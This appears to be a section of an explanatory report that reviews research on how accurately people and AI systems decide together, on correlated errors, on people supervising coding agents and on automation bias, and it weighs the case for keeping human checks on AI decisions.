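Suppose that one of these physicians reviewed the AI's diagnoses, and that her errors were independent of the AI's. In 53 per cent of cases only the AI would be right, and in 6 per cent only the physician would be. If she always knew which to believe, she would raise accuracy from 83 to 89 per cent. If she always preferred her own diagnosis, accuracy would fall to 36 per cent. She could lower accuracy much more than she could raise it, so she can help only by overruling the AI rarely and for good reasons.

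### What people and AI achieve together

The largest collection of evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The results are in Hedges' g, an effect size almost the same as Cohen's d but with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

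| Person and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with an AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. So the AI helped people considerably, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them would have done alone.

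In one set of experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at one task and better at another. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A more skilled person is also more likely to be right when the AI is wrong.

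In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Results were better when people and AI created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose between fixed options. On creative tasks, people and AI together did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), but this gain could be due to chance. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

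The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments. Margondai and colleagues also caution that most of the experiments predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems. But the same pattern appeared in the trial by Goh and colleagues, where GPT-4 alone did much better on difficult cases than physicians did with its help.

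A more recent paper, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), re-analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final decision. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Clinician right when overruling the AI |
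|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Clinicians working with AI did better than either clinicians or AI alone in the three studies where the clinicians were slightly better than the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was better.

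The last column shows why. Suppose the clinician never changes an answer on which she and the AI agree. Each correct override then adds one right answer to the AI's total and each wrong override removes one, so she improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right. Campagner and colleagues prove this, and also that switching to the AI's answers improves on the person's own only if more than half of the switches are right.

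They describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that clinicians in those studies overruled the AI too often. When a clinician was right and the AI was wrong, she kept her answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time, but when she was wrong and the AI was right, she rejected its advice 59 to 84 per cent of the time. The people judging coloured dots similarly made too little use of an aid that was 93 per cent reliable. The clinicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The AI in all four studies was simulated, and clinicians might respond differently to a product they know.

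### Why shared evidence limits the gain

A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of having it. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 per cent.

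Now suppose the AI reads the same scan as the doctor and makes exactly the same mistakes. Its agreement adds nothing, so the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will believe it is 83 per cent, and may start a treatment the patient almost certainly does not need.

The paper's model shows how this mistake, correlation neglect, can make a person with an AI less accurate than the AI alone. It concerns estimates of a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. In a simplified version, evidence comes in equal pieces, and general knowledge about such patients is worth one piece. The person has P further pieces, the AI has A, and S of these are the same. If the person treats all of the AI's evidence as new, the average squared errors are:

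- person alone: 1 / (1 + P)
- AI alone: 1 / (1 + A)
- person with AI: 1 / T + 2S / T², where T = 1 + P + A

T is the amount of evidence the person thinks she has. The term 2S / T² is the cost of the overlap.

The table gives the errors for a person with 4 pieces of evidence and an AI with 8. The person sees the AI's estimate but not the individual pieces of evidence behind it. Without the AI, her error is 0.200.

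| Pieces shared | AI alone | Person with AI, ideal use | Person with AI, treating all its evidence as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.124 |

Even an ideal user improves less on the AI's estimate as their evidence overlaps more, because she has less evidence that the AI lacks. When the AI has all four of her pieces of evidence, she can do no better than copy its estimate. A user who counts the shared evidence twice gives too much weight to it and to any errors in it. With three or more shared pieces, this user does worse than the AI alone, though still much better than she would without it.

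Improving the AI can also make the person's contribution harmful. The paper argues that the proportion of the AI's evidence that people already have stays roughly constant as the AI improves, because it keeps drawing on the same kinds of source. Suppose that proportion is a quarter. When the AI has 8 pieces of evidence, the error is 0.111 for the AI alone and 0.101 for the person with the AI. When it has 12 pieces, the error is 0.077 for the AI alone and 0.080 for the person with the AI. If people keep making this mistake, a good enough AI will always do better alone.

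These results come from mathematics rather than from data on real users, and nobody has measured the overlap for most jobs. Still, they suggest that developers could train an AI to predict what its users tend to miss, or design an interface that separates new information from what the user already knows.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a stricter limit. They argue that if two parties' errors are too highly correlated, no rule for combining their answers and stated confidence can beat the better party. Their simple formula for the limit applies only when both parties are close to guessing, so it is a poor guide to whether people should check a highly accurate AI. It also leaves out discussions in which the person and the AI reach an answer neither had at the start.

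Under the ideal-user formula, if a person is half as sensitive as the AI, giving her judgement any weight lowers accuracy once the correlation between the errors in their scores reaches 0.5. Their errors could easily be this correlated if she looks at the same image as the AI and finds the same cases difficult.

### How well do people supervise AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and delivers the finished work. Its supervisor decides whether to accept it, often without having followed the steps.

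Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have revealed most of the errors.

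This supervision was poor, but it was probably better than none. The agent alone would have left all 71 defects in place, so the reviewers improved its work unless they also broke a lot of correct code. Checking a program is easier in one respect than checking a diagnosis, because a reviewer who suspects a mistake can test the suspicion by running the program on an example. A doctor who disagrees with an AI may have only her own judgement to rely on.

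Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewing finds more errors.

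Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, it would wear off between a good agent's failures, which might be dozens of tasks apart. Two-thirds of the experiment's tasks contained a defect, so it may overstate how well people supervise agents at work.

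Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some described approving an agent's commands without examining them. One said that users "do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving" if they get the result they want, and another rarely looked at the agent's work unless something failed. The interviews don't measure how often people approve commands unread. Several users did it deliberately for unimportant work, which is reasonable if a mistake would be easy to notice and undo. Approving unread is much riskier if the command deletes files or sends money.

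### Does making people correct errors help?

A much larger experiment tested ways to improve checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

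Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort. But the extra effort also discouraged needless corrections. Overall accuracy was 68 per cent for this group and 66 per cent for the other, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

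A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect. Whether people could recognise the error mattered more. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics, but sceptics rejected more correct suggestions. Scepticism helped here because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, sceptics' needless corrections could easily outnumber the errors they caught, so this result does not mean that employers should always choose sceptics.

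Most of these participants were online workers with no stake in the figures, and people may be more careful in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four, all of which used experts on tasks that suited their work. But expertise protects people only partially. In the mammography experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists were right on fewer than half of the images when the supposed AI gave wrong advice.

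### The case for keeping human checks

One reason to keep a person involved is that she may have information the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Researchers still call such situations "broken-leg cases".

The objection is that people see broken legs where there are none. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 insurance claims and gets 200 wrong. In 20 of those, a reviewer has information that the AI lacked, such as a phone call from the customer. If she overrules the AI only in those cases, errors fall to 180. If she also overrules it in 50 other cases, and the AI was right in 40 of them, errors rise to 210, which is more than if she had never intervened, even though she recognised every real exception.

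Counting errors equally may still give the wrong answer. If each of the 20 exceptions would have left a family homeless, and the 40 new errors only delay a payment by a week, the reviewer is worth having. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy, which isn't enough to decide whether to keep a check meant to prevent rare disasters. An organisation could reduce the harm from mistaken overrulings by asking the reviewer to state what information she has that the AI didn't have.

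A second argument is accountability. People who lose a job or a benefit because of an AI's decision may want someone to explain the decision and correct it. Some decisions also involve judgements about fairness that accuracy tests cannot settle. But naming a responsible person does not give her the power to prevent harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. They argue that an overseer must know when to act and be able to do so. The operator of the Uber test car was responsible for its driving, but its system warned her too late to prevent the collision.

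According to Gaube and colleagues, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. A company covered by this rule cannot remove its overseers just because the AI is more accurate than they are. But if it employs someone to approve every output without giving her the time or knowledge to find errors, it adds a cost and perhaps some new mistakes. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

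Their framework also shows that people can oversee an AI without approving each output. One person might be able to stop the system or change a decision while it runs. Others could look for patterns across thousands of decisions, such as falling accuracy or unfair treatment of one group, and have the developers correct the system. A reviewer who cannot improve on the AI in a single case may still discover from a month of results that it has begun to fail. This kind of review also avoids the harm of overruling good decisions one at a time.

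Checking an AI's work gives staff some practice for when it stops working, although clicking "approve" all day preserves little skill. Bengio and colleagues mention that organisations can test staff periodically or run "reliance drills" to detect overreliance. For example, a company could plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many its reviewers catch. It should also count how often they reject correct work, because a reviewer who catches every planted error by rejecting nearly everything would make a good AI's results worse.
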